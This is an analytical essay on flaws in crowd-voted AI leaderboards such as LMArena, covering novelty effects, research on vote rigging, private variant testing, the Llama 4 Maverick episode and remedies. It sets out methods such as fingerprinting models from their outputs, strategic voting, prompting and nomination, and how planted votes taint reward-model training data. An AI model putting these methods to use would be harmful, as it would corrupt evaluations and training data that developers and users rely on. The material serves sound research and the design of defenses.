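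The Bradley–Terry model can't separate these explanations because it gives each model one fixed strength for the whole period. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as an older one but wins 56% of their 8,000 comparisons in its first month and 50% of the next 2,000. The first month's votes put it 42 points ahead. Pooling all 10,000 votes still puts it 33 points ahead, with a small margin of error, although voters no longer prefer it. The result would be the same if the early lead had come from enthusiasts who later left.

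Adding a term for each model's age, as style control does for length, can only partly correct for novelty. Two models on the same site age at the same rate, so the difference in their ages stays constant. If novelty wore off by the same amount every day, its effect on their comparisons would also stay constant, and the fit would count it as a permanent difference in strength. The fit can detect novelty that fades quickly at first and then levels off, because the results between the two models would change over the first few weeks, but the results would also change if the voters changed.

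### The rush to nano-banana

In August 2025, people began to praise an unidentified image model on LMArena codenamed "nano-banana". Google announced on 26 August that it was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (de Guerre, 2025, *Building next-gen visuals with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image*). According to LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?*, the model attracted more than 5 million votes to the site, over 2.5 million of them for the model itself. The site had collected just over 3 million votes in its first two years.

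Google's nano-banana model entered LMArena's image-editing leaderboard in first place with 1,362 points, according to Beebom's *The Mysterious Nano-Banana Image Model is From Google*. Its 171-point lead was the largest LMArena had ever recorded. XAGI Labs' *nano-banana is Gemini‑2.5‑Flash‑Image, beating Flux Kontext by 170 Elo* names Flux Kontext as the runner-up.

Nano-banana was very probably better than the runner-up at what people were asking for. Its 171-point lead means it should win 73% of comparisons between the two. If novelty were the only cause, people would be choosing the unfamiliar result in 73 of every 100 pairs of equal quality, which is hard to believe. A bias that raised the chance of winning an even match to 55% would account for only 35 points.

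However, visitors may have started asking for different things. LMArena's visitors praised nano-banana for following complicated instructions and keeping a person recognizable from one edit to the next. If many people came to try those skills, a larger share of the votes would have been on the tasks it did best. People hunting for the model also had a reason to vote quickly, since voting showed them whether they had found it, and some may have favored whichever picture looked like its work.

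LMArena found evidence that the rush changed the prompts, though in a different part of the site. On 2 September it reported that its vision arena, where chatbots answer questions about pictures, was receiving requests to draw pictures from people who had not switched on image output. It used an AI model to filter out those votes, and six days later it had a similar filter on the text arena. Those requests were easy to recognize because the models couldn't fulfill them. A shift toward requests that suit one image editor is much harder to filter, because each request is reasonable.

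### Evidence on whether novelty fades

Arena's rules account for the possibility that a score changes after launch. Since September 2025, a model that earned its score anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model can enter the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, although most have more. The margin of error at 1,000 votes is roughly ±20 points, which doesn't account for novelty or for who was voting.

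OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2 entered the leaderboards in April 2026. On 5 May, Arena updated the model's score to reflect votes from the site's full user base, and said that scores settle as more of the public uses a model. The pool of voters had changed, so this example supports the third explanation more than novelty bias.

The same difficulty affects scores tracked over a longer period. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* follows models through the spring and summer of 2025, measuring them against Mixtral 8x7B's fixed score. Scores changed during that time, but hard prompts and coding requests also became more common, and the site launched a new interface in late May. The interface let people continue a conversation after voting, with the winning answer carried over and two new models chosen for the next round.

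About 30% of votes came from these later rounds, and counting them changed the ranking. All the Gemini models lost points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained. The decline was smaller when LMArena looked only at conversations in which the previous winner was also a Gemini model, so part of it came from having to continue another company's answer rather than from Gemini's novelty wearing off. The importance of length and formatting stayed fairly stable over the period, which is some evidence against a rapid change in voters' tastes.

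In votes from the one-model chats, Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation, which looks like the opposite of novelty bias. Voters may like a style they have just got used to, or models may do better work when they continue text from their own family, as the Gemini results suggest.

In Chen and colleagues' 2024 data, the stronger model's share of decided votes stayed steady, which loosely limits how large a slowly fading novelty effect could be. If the stronger model in a pair was usually the newer one, fading novelty should have gradually lowered that share. An effect that disappeared within a few weeks of launch could easily have gone unnoticed.

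Companies that test changes to their websites have long dealt with novelty effects. They show a new design to some users and the old one to the rest, and people sometimes click on a new button just to find out what it does. The measured improvement then shrinks over the following weeks. To catch this, analysts compare results by how long each user has had the new design. The opposite can also happen when regular users dislike a change at first and then get used to it.

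Psychologists have found that familiarity often increases liking. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed that people gave more favorable ratings to nonsense words, unfamiliar characters and photographs of faces that they had seen more often. If that applied to AI outputs, a new style would start at a disadvantage. But in 2013 Aaron Meskin and colleagues reported that students who repeatedly saw paintings by Thomas Kinkade, known for glowing cottages and sentimental landscapes, came to like them less. Many generated pictures have a similar polish, and gwern grew tired of them after thousands of ratings. Neither experiment used AI outputs, so it is unclear whether familiarity would make people like them more or less.

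Arena's published scores aren't enough to settle the question. Researchers could use its historical leaderboards to check whether new models tend to lose points after launch, but a pooled score changes slowly, as the example of the 10,000 votes showed, and they couldn't tell from the scores alone what caused a decline.

An experiment could do better by keeping the outputs fixed. When a model launches, the site would save several hundred pairs of answers, each with one answer from the new model and one from an older rival. It would show a random half of the pairs to regular voters and first-time visitors. Six months later, it would show the other half to the same regular voters and a new group of first-time visitors. Nobody would see a pair twice, the prompts would not change with the site's users, and unannounced updates to the model could not affect the saved answers.

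If regular voters liked the new model less after six months of seeing its outputs, while first-time visitors liked it as much as earlier first-time visitors had, that would be good evidence of novelty bias. An equal decline in both groups would suggest that tastes in general had changed, and no decline in either would suggest that the model really was better. To detect a difference of three percentage points between the changes in the two groups, the site would need about 8,700 independent votes from each group on each occasion, or 35,000 in all. LMArena was collecting that many every few hours in late 2025. It would be harder to find first-time visitors who hadn't already seen the model's style elsewhere, especially if the model had become popular.

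## Votes cast to move a ranking

Strategic voters choose whichever output will move the ranking the way they want, while voters swayed by headings or bright colors still choose the output they like better. For example, someone who wants Claude to win might recognize an answer about a leaking tap as Claude's and vote for it without reading it, and the log would record that vote the same way as an honest one.

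### Who gains from a higher rank

Developers have the most obvious motive to cheat, since a high rank brings publicity, customers and investors. Google's chief scientist cited a high place on Chatbot Arena as evidence of a new model's success, as Zhao, Rush and Goyal noted in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). Developers are also well placed to cheat because they can keep records of what their own model writes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that Chatbot Arena told them when testing would begin and under which alias.

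Fans who vote to raise a favorite model's ranking gain only satisfaction, but there are many of them and they don't need to coordinate. Some of the people looking for nano-banana may have voted this way.

People with no connection to AI can also make money from the ranking. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, they trade contracts that pay out if, for example, a particular company or model comes first on Arena's text leaderboard. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), trading in Polymarket's monthly contracts peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. Trading over the 15 months from August 2025 totaled about $200 million.

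Bettors can profit by reading the ranking well. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes a trader who made $10,000 in a few hours after noticing that others had misread a ranking site. A bettor could also use false votes to move the ranking instead of predicting it. The change would only need to be in place when the markets check the leaderboard, at a fixed time. For the December 2026 contracts, Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon. If Arena threw out the false votes a day later, the bets might already have paid out.

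Something similar may have happened with music. In June 2026 a song briefly reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart. Traders on Kalshi had put the chance of a number one that month at about 2.5%. After Kalshi settled the bets, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a security vendor's account of the case, notes that no public proof links the streams to the bets.

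The wording of a contract affects how easy it is to cheat. On 24 November 2026, three Google models led the version of the leaderboard that both markets use, with 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 points. Polymarket's contract names a company, so to make Google lose, a cheat would have had to lift a rival above all three. Kalshi's contracts name single models, so a cheat would only have had to lift the second model above the first. The 11-point gap between those two means that the leader wins only 51.6% of their head-to-head votes. But there was far less money in Kalshi's contracts. The October ones drew about $97,000 in trading, and a cheat could hope to win only part of that.

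There is little evidence that anyone has rigged an arena. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts. A forum user has claimed to have voted on the site with a script and won more than $10,000 by betting on the result. LMArena replied that its defenses filter out such votes. The post was removed, reportedly at the company's request, so outsiders can't check either account. In a small live test on 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program that got past two bot detectors, submitted 100 prompts to Chatbot Arena and cast votes. It voted only for ties to avoid affecting the ranking, so the test shows that a program could vote but not that its votes would have passed later checks. The other results in this section come from simulations on recorded votes and from tests of whether software can recognize a model.

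### Why hidden names are weak protection

An arena's main safeguard is hiding the models' names, which keeps voters from recognizing the model they want to favor. A fan of Claude who sees only "Model A" and "Model B" has to guess which one is Claude, and wrong guesses cancel out right ones.

Arena hides the models' names only until a visitor votes, so visitors can learn which patterns in the answers belong to which model. Castle asked variations of one question on the site and soon noticed that Google's answers tended to open with the same word, while Anthropic's had a different structure.

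Software is better than people at identifying which model wrote an answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues collected answers from 22 models and trained simple programs to tell one model's answers from the rest. With well-chosen prompts, programs that used only how often each word appeared were more than 95% accurate for most models. Even using answer length alone was better than guessing. Asking a model who it is also worked more than 90% of the time, but Chatbot Arena discards votes when an answer contains a model's name.

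The 95% figure is a little less impressive than it sounds, because a site that picks evenly among 129 models shows any given model in fewer than two of every 100 pairs. If the program also wrongly flags 5% of other models' answers, it will raise more false alarms than correct identifications. Votes cast on false alarms waste the attacker's effort, but they are spread across many models and so do little to undo the attack.

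Recognizing a model's answers is harder when the attacker can't choose the prompt. Fleisig and colleagues took answers from an arena's records, a quarter of them written by the target model, and tried to identify that model's answers. For models with downloadable weights, more than 80% of their most confident identifications were generally right. For OpenAI's models, which they could reach only through an online service, 40% to 50% were right, compared with 25% for guessing. They used a very simple method for OpenAI's models, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

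Voters can often identify the model behind an image even when they don't choose the prompt. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) generated more than 150,000 images with 19 models, using 280 prompts from Artificial Analysis's image arena. They matched each new image to the model whose other images for the same prompt it most resembled, and were right about 87% of the time. For five prompts that separated the models especially well, accuracy was close to 99%.

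The method works because an image model tends to produce similar images each time it gets the same prompt. Ten requests for a sleeping fox may produce ten similar foxes in similar light, while another model may produce a different set of similar foxes. Even two sizes of the same version of Stable Diffusion were mistaken for each other only about 3% of the time. An arena could strip headings and bold type from text to make models harder to recognize, but it can't remove a picture's style without removing much of what people are voting on.

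### How many votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues added simulated votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. Their attacker voted only when the program recognized the target model, always for it or always against it. Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-place model to first took 3,127 votes, while moving a model up four places from 129th took 381.

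The more votes a model already has, the harder its rating is to move. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that has won 58% of its 5,000 votes would drop 11 points after roughly 140 extra losses. With 84,000 votes and the same win rate, the same drop would take about 2,300. New models are therefore the easiest to move, and they can already be in first place. Gemini 4 Carbon was first in November 2026 with no more than about 5,000 votes.

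Attackers also have to wait for the target model to appear. In the simulation, casting the 3,127 votes that lifted a model from fifth to first took 206,000 prompts, because the model was usually absent. That many prompts would be much easier to notice than the votes. But a site may show new models more often to collect votes on them quickly, which would shorten the wait. In the live test by Zhao and colleagues, one family of models wrote 20% of the answers, and its developer released it two days later.

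Careless votes can also change a model's rank, although nobody controls the direction. Zhao and colleagues took about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and the third did not move. When 10% of the votes were instead cast to raise a target model, all three target models rose by at least four places.

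The three models ranked 21st, 36th and 39th, where scores are often close, so a shift of a few places may not mean much. But it is not extreme to assume that 10% of votes are careless, since Midjourney estimated that perhaps as much as half the use of its rating scheme was abuse.

### Moving a model by voting on others

An attacker can change a model's score without waiting for it to appear in a matchup, because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together. Suppose A beat C in 60 votes out of 100, B beat D in 60 out of 100, and C and D split their 100 votes evenly, so A and B are tied. If someone then adds 20 votes for C over D, C moves 58 points ahead of D. A's wins over C now count for more than B's wins over D, so A also moves 58 points ahead of B, although nobody has cast a new vote on either. On a real site the effect is weaker because A and B have also met each other and many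 of the same opponents.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how far rigged votes could raise a model's ranking, using data from 1.7 million votes covering 129 models. When the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes chosen for their effect on the target model raised it by about 10 places on average. An attacker who was shown the same number of pairs but voted only when the target appeared raised it by about four places. When the site never showed the target, votes on other models still raised it by five or six places.

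A more realistic simulation used 25 models and about 23,000 real votes, and a program had to guess the models' names. An attacker with the full voting record raised a target by about five places on average, and one with only the public scores raised it by about three. Correcting the ranking for answer length didn't prevent the attack. The targets were all weak or middling models, so these results are little evidence of how hard it would be to take first place.

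### Skewed prompts and extra models

In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models to compare several ways to raise a model's rank. Because the Bradley–Terry ranking matches a Borda count, they expected arenas to share the weaknesses that the Borda count is known to have in elections. In their comparison, an attacker could add up to 10,000 votes or prompts, or ten models.

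| Strategy | Largest gain | Must the attacker recognize models? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with each vote calculated for the best effect | 20 places | Yes, all of them |
| Voting by a simple rule | 15 places | Only the target |
| Choosing prompts that suit the target | 15 places | No |
| Adding other models | 15 places | No |
| Adding models and choosing prompts | 45 places | No |

The simple rule is to vote for the target when it appears and otherwise for the worse answer, which pulls down the strong models that the target has to pass. The rule put 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the calculated votes. Under either method, fewer than 2,000 votes could raise many of the models by two or three places.

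Strategic prompting can move a ranking even when every vote is honest. Someone who knows that a model is unusually good at Hungarian writes only in Hungarian and votes for the better answer each time. The model wins more often than it would on the site's usual mix of prompts, so its score rises. In the simulation, Hungarian prompts moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and Croatian prompts moved a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd. Choosing prompts by type of task, such as mathematics or creative writing, raised models by up to 14 places.

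The estimated gains from choosing a language may be too high. Fleisig and colleagues made the extra votes by copying existing ones, and a language needed only 20 votes to qualify. With so few votes, a model could lead in a language by luck, and copying the votes would exaggerate that lead. Someone who wrote new prompts instead would probably get less favorable results. Consistent with this, models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer votes.

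Strategic nomination means entering extra models to help a target model. It works because the order of two models can depend on whether a third is present. If model A does better against some weaker model than its closest rivals do, adding ten copies of the weaker model can move A above those rivals. Most targets rose between one and seven places, but the model in 19th place rose to fourth.

The choice of which models to include can affect a ranking even when nobody cheats. Removing one family of models at a time from the real data moved the other models by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random could explain only part of that change.

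The gain of 45 places is a worst case, and only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places from the combined strategy. Models just below a tight cluster were the easiest to raise by voting or by adding models, because a few points took them past several rivals. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try these strategies on a live ranking.

To test whether a larger record gives better protection, the study varied the dataset from a quarter of its original size to double. Changing 10% of the votes produced about the same gain at each size, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in line with the total. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000 votes. Arena's code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the one in the study. A large total mostly protects models that already have many votes, so a new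 model benefits less.

### Defenses and their costs

If Chatbot Arena had no defenses, the attack that Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the program that recognizes the target. Their co-authors include Angelopoulos and Chiang, who helped build Chatbot Arena. The team told the site's operators about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on countermeasures. The site already had bot detection and limits on voting, and it was adding logins.

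Requiring a login means attackers have to pay for accounts, and a limit on votes per account means they need many. Honest visitors usually have an email address they can use, so logging in costs them little. But some will leave rather than register, and people who no longer feel anonymous may ask different questions, which would change what the site measures.

The site could also ignore repeated prompts or give them less weight, so an attacker would need a new prompt and a newly trained program each time. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that this would cost $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 to move a model from fifth place to first. The actual cost may be lower, because the program that Min and colleagues trained could recognize models from their answers to prompts it had never seen.

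Anomaly detection looks for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. On pairs that didn't include the target model, it caught simulated attackers who voted at random but missed those who followed the public ranking. The site could catch them too by publishing slightly wrong scores and watching for voters who follow the errors, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. Discarding votes that contradict the current scores also helped only partly. With the strictest filter that Min and colleagues tried, the attacker still gained about six places, down from about ten. Such a filter also discards honest upsets, the votes that would reveal an overrated model.

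Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping people from viewing many pairs without voting, because attackers do this while waiting for the target model to appear. A strict rule would also stop many innocent visitors, because most conversations on Arena end without a vote.

None of these measures would do much about strategic prompting, where the votes are honest. To counter it, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian prompts can't dominate the ranking. But if Hungarian always counts as much as English, each Hungarian vote carries a lot of weight when there are few of them, and a few dozen could change a model's rank. Giving each language a fixed weight based on how many people use it would limit the damage from either kind of attack, although someone would have to choose the weights. Grouping by topic is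 harder because topics have no clear boundaries.

Against added models, Fleisig and colleagues tested a harmonic weighting, which gives more weight to wins by strong models. They first rank the models by their head-to-head results, and then give the wins of the model at rank r the weight

weight = (1 − β) + β / r

With β at zero, every win counts equally, as it does now. At 0.75, a win by the first-place model has a weight of 1 and a win by the tenth-place model 0.325. That setting cut the largest gain from added models from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. At full strength, the average gain rose to 4.39. The weighting therefore prevents the most extreme jumps but leaves small ones as easy as before. It also changes the order of some models even when nobody is cheating.

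The Pacific island countries of Kiribati and Nauru allow a rough comparison. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and Nauru uses a harmonic version. Political scientists have found strategic voting and strategic nomination in both countries, but these tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru.

Betting sites could remove part of the motive for rigging a ranking. Castle suggests that they delay payment until the source of the ranking has finished checking for fraud, and that they keep each market small compared with what it would cost to rig. A delay would stop a bettor from profiting from a false result that is soon corrected, but it would not deter a developer who wants a good headline on launch day.

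### What planted votes leave in training data

When an arena finds false votes, it can delete them and refit the ranking. By then, it may have released the records, or a developer may have trained on them. The votes can't be deleted from a trained reward model, because they have changed how it scores every output, and any chatbot tuned against it has learned from those scores. To undo this, developers would need to know which votes were false and retrain both models without them.

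Random false votes mostly weaken the preferences a reward model learns, while false votes for one target model train it to favor that model's habits, such as the length and tone of its answers. Someone who only wanted to win a bet on Gemini could therefore make an unrelated chatbot trained with that reward model sound slightly more like Gemini. The simple rule from Fleisig and colleagues' study may do more harm, because an attacker following it always votes for the worse answer when the target is absent, which trains the reward model to prefer worse answers.

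These studies measured changes in rankings and did not train reward models on the rigged votes, so the size of the effect on such models is unknown. A few hundred false votes would probably have little effect in a large dataset, but the risk is greater in a small one, or in a rare language where one group supplied most of the votes. Fleisig and colleagues warn that if an attacker skews an arena's prompts and developers later reuse them as a test, the test will favor models similar to the one the attacker wanted to help. Deleting the votes would not fix this, because the prompts would remain. An arena could limit the damage from false votes by giving every released vote a permanent number and publishing a list of those it later withdraws, so that developers could leave them out when training their next model.

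## How developers select and tune models for the vote

A ranking can mislead even if every vote is honest, because developers decide which models people vote on. A company about to release a chatbot usually has several candidates trained in slightly different ways. If it can test them all on an arena under made-up names and publish only the best result, the published score will tend to be too high.

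### The best of 27

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points (a published margin of about ±20), which is typical after 1,000 votes. By chance, the highest of the 27 scores will be on average two standard errors, or about 20 points, above the variants' true score. That is roughly the gap between first and fifth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Entering two variants would add about 6 points, ten about 15 and fifty about 22, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

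The margin of error doesn't include this advantage, because it is calculated as if the developer had tested one model and published the score regardless of the result. The advantage disappears if the site discards the test votes and collects new ones for the chosen variant, but it shrinks only gradually if the site pools old and new votes. With pooling, a third of the advantage, or about 7 points, would remain after 2,000 further votes.

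Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing among them is only partly a matter of luck. If their true strengths had a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of the 27 would score about 45 points above the average variant, and about 36 of those points would reflect a real advantage, at least in winning arena votes.

### What Meta, Google and others tested

The main evidence that developers choose among variants in this way comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers who wrote it work at Cohere, which enters models on the site. They began investigating in late 2024, after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than they expected. Cohere would benefit from the reforms they propose, although their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions with no model to promote.

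"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on about 5,800 comparisons collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, in which the unnamed models were asked who had made them. It attributes 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, but none to an academic lab. All 27 of Meta's variants were on the site in March, just before the company launched Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought its total to 43. Models sometimes name the wrong company, so a few attributions may be wrong. Meta's count may also be unusually high because the study took place just before the launch.

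To test how much a developer could gain from a second entry, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained those four places by luck. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

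### Who gets the data

Developers also learn from the prompts people send to their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Chatbot Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Some developers get more prompts from the site than others, partly because it showed some models much more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Developers can also collect more prompts by entering more private variants. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt the model receives, but if another company hosts it, the developer may have to request a 20% sample.

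The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This leaves their developers with little new data and can distort the ranking. If visitors start asking for more code, a retired model that codes well keeps a score based on the old mix of requests. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

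Recent prompts are valuable because people often ask the same things. Cohere received 197,217 single-question conversations through the site between November 2024 and April 2025, and about a fifth were duplicates. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word.

To estimate how much a developer could gain from such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, keeping the amount of training the same but varying the share of examples that came from the arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and used GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

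| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to the arena. That may be right, but MMLU is a poor way to test it, because a model could become much better at answering open-ended questions in general without improving on the exam. Open-ended prompts from another source would have been a fairer comparison.

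### Arena's reply

In its published reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants before release, and to mark the models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten models at once, Arena would also label the score provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Arena disputed most of the other criticisms.

It denied that private testing was an unstated policy, pointing out that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the rules had been unclear on that point.

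Arena also denied favoring big labs. It replied that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that since the start of 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the charge of favoring particular companies, but being allowed to submit many variants helps a company that has dozens of them more than a university lab with one finished model.

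The dispute over data shares was mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own, 40.9%, which includes open-weight models such as Llama. The paper gives 38.6% for open-weight and fully open-source models together, so the two sides roughly agree on the combined share. Arena added that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, because this improved visitors' experience. That makes sense for a free service, but it also means that the leading developers collect the most data.

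Arena and the researchers were much further apart on how many points private testing can add. Arena rejected a claim of 100 points or more because it came from a simulation whose spread of scores the researchers had chosen. The paper's text now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still gives about 100 for ten. Even a 50-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27. That is much more than the error after 1,000 votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between variants.

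Arena estimated that the gain from luck was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fell toward zero as new votes arrived. If each variant had 3,000 votes, a simple calculation that assumes the variants are equally good gives about 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible. Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good test should help developers find their best model. But the votes can only identify the variant that voters like best, and that variant may have won because it used headings in its answers.

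Arena pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, which the paper originally omitted but now includes. Arena also objected, correctly, that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge instead of votes on the site. ArenaHard's rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on arena data.

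### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants privately and sets no fixed limit, both in the version in force on 30 April 2026 and in a later one. Arena shares these results only with the developer, who can withdraw an unreleased model before the test is complete. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it always finishes the test and publishes the score. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

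Arena doesn't say how many new votes a privately tested model needs after release to lose its "preliminary" tag. Developers receive conversation data from the private tests. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, limited this data to samples of up to 20% of the votes, while the 2026 version gives no percentage.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended five reforms, and Arena has fully adopted one, a public list of retired models. It has partly adopted another, fairer selection of models. Public models are now typically equally likely to appear, with some adjustments. Arena has not banned developers from withholding scores, limited private variants (the researchers suggested three at a time), or promised to retire open and proprietary models at the same rate.

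The April rules also let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. Changing the system prompt is an easy way to alter a model's tone and formatting without any training. Arena dropped the sentence allowing this from the later version of the rules but did not add a ban.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

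In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and promoted its second place on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model in second place was a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which the public could not download.

Meta had disclosed in its own materials that the score came from an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality". *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), a blog post based on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that researchers who compared the two versions found that the ranked one used more emojis and gave longer answers. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants.

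LMArena responded that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to update its rules, and added the downloadable version to the site, where it entered the ranking in about 32nd place.

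The votes for the experimental version were real, but many readers took its score as a measure of the model they could download. Under the 2026 rules, a developer that wants a score published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. This prevents a developer from substituting one model for another but not from tuning a model to win votes, so Meta could have kept second place by releasing the chattier version.

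### Entering the same model twice

A developer can gain from entering extra models even if all of them stay on the public leaderboard. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this effect for clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model. They assumed that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Clones can help through luck alone, whereas the extra models that Fleisig and colleagues tested worked by changing which opponents a model faced.

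Each clone's score has its own random error, and the developer benefits from whichever copy scores highest. The clone also becomes a new opponent for every other model, which can raise or lower their scores. Hays and colleagues proved that with enough models and votes, this effect on scores is too small to cancel the benefit of an extra copy. Adding a clone therefore helps the developer if the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard that matters to them. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

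To estimate how much clones could help in practice, the researchers simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. On leaderboards with fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, such as coding, a single clone raised some models by seven or more places. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller because it has more votes per pair. The models at the very top gained almost nothing, so cloning seems mainly to help models in the crowded middle of a ranking.

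You-Rank-We-Rank, a proposed remedy for cloning, requires each developer to rank its own models. No model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1,490 and the second 1,510, the site lowers the second to 1,490. If the scores are reversed, the first keeps its 1,510. The developer's highest score is always that of the copy it ranked higher, so the other copy gives it no extra chance at a high score. The site doesn't need to know which models are clones.

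In the simulations, this rule reduced the average gain from cloning to about zero, though a few models still gained up to two places. It also brought the ranking closer to the true order, unless developers were very bad at ranking their own models.

Developers may have reasons to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one that could lead the open-weight leaderboard. If the company honestly ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low score for that model also lowers the open-weight model's score. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard would remove this problem, but the same two models could then appear in a different order on different leaderboards.

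The rule has another loophole because models arrive one at a time. A developer could enter a clone, see its score, and rank a new clone above it, repeating this until one gets a lucky score. The rule also doesn't stop developers from selecting a variant that got lucky in private tests. Hays and colleagues point out that this luck doesn't carry over if the site uses only new votes for the public score.

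### Training for the next place up

Developers can also train their models for the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt analyzed this as a game between developers in *Leaderboard Incentives* (ICML 2026). Each developer can pay for training that raises its test score without improving the model in general, and earns a reward that depends on its rank. The paper covers tests with fixed questions rather than public votes, but the incentives are similar.

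There is a proof that if the competition ever settles, the models end up in the right order and no developer trains for the test. But it can't settle if overtaking the next model costs less than the higher place is worth. Suppose the developer of a weaker model trains it a little and moves ahead of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer does the same and retakes the lead. The first developer has now paid for training that gained it nothing, so it has a reason to stop. If it does, its rival can stop too, which gives the first developer a reason to start again. Arenas seem prone to this cycle, since only a few points separate many of their models.

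The proposed remedy is "tune-before-test", in which the organizer gives every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Such training has diminishing returns, so once every model has had plenty, a developer gains little by adding more. The researchers tried this on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, with a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of two models. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have taken at least 384,668. That figure is extrapolated far beyond the measured results, so its exact value is unreliable, but the effect is clearly large.

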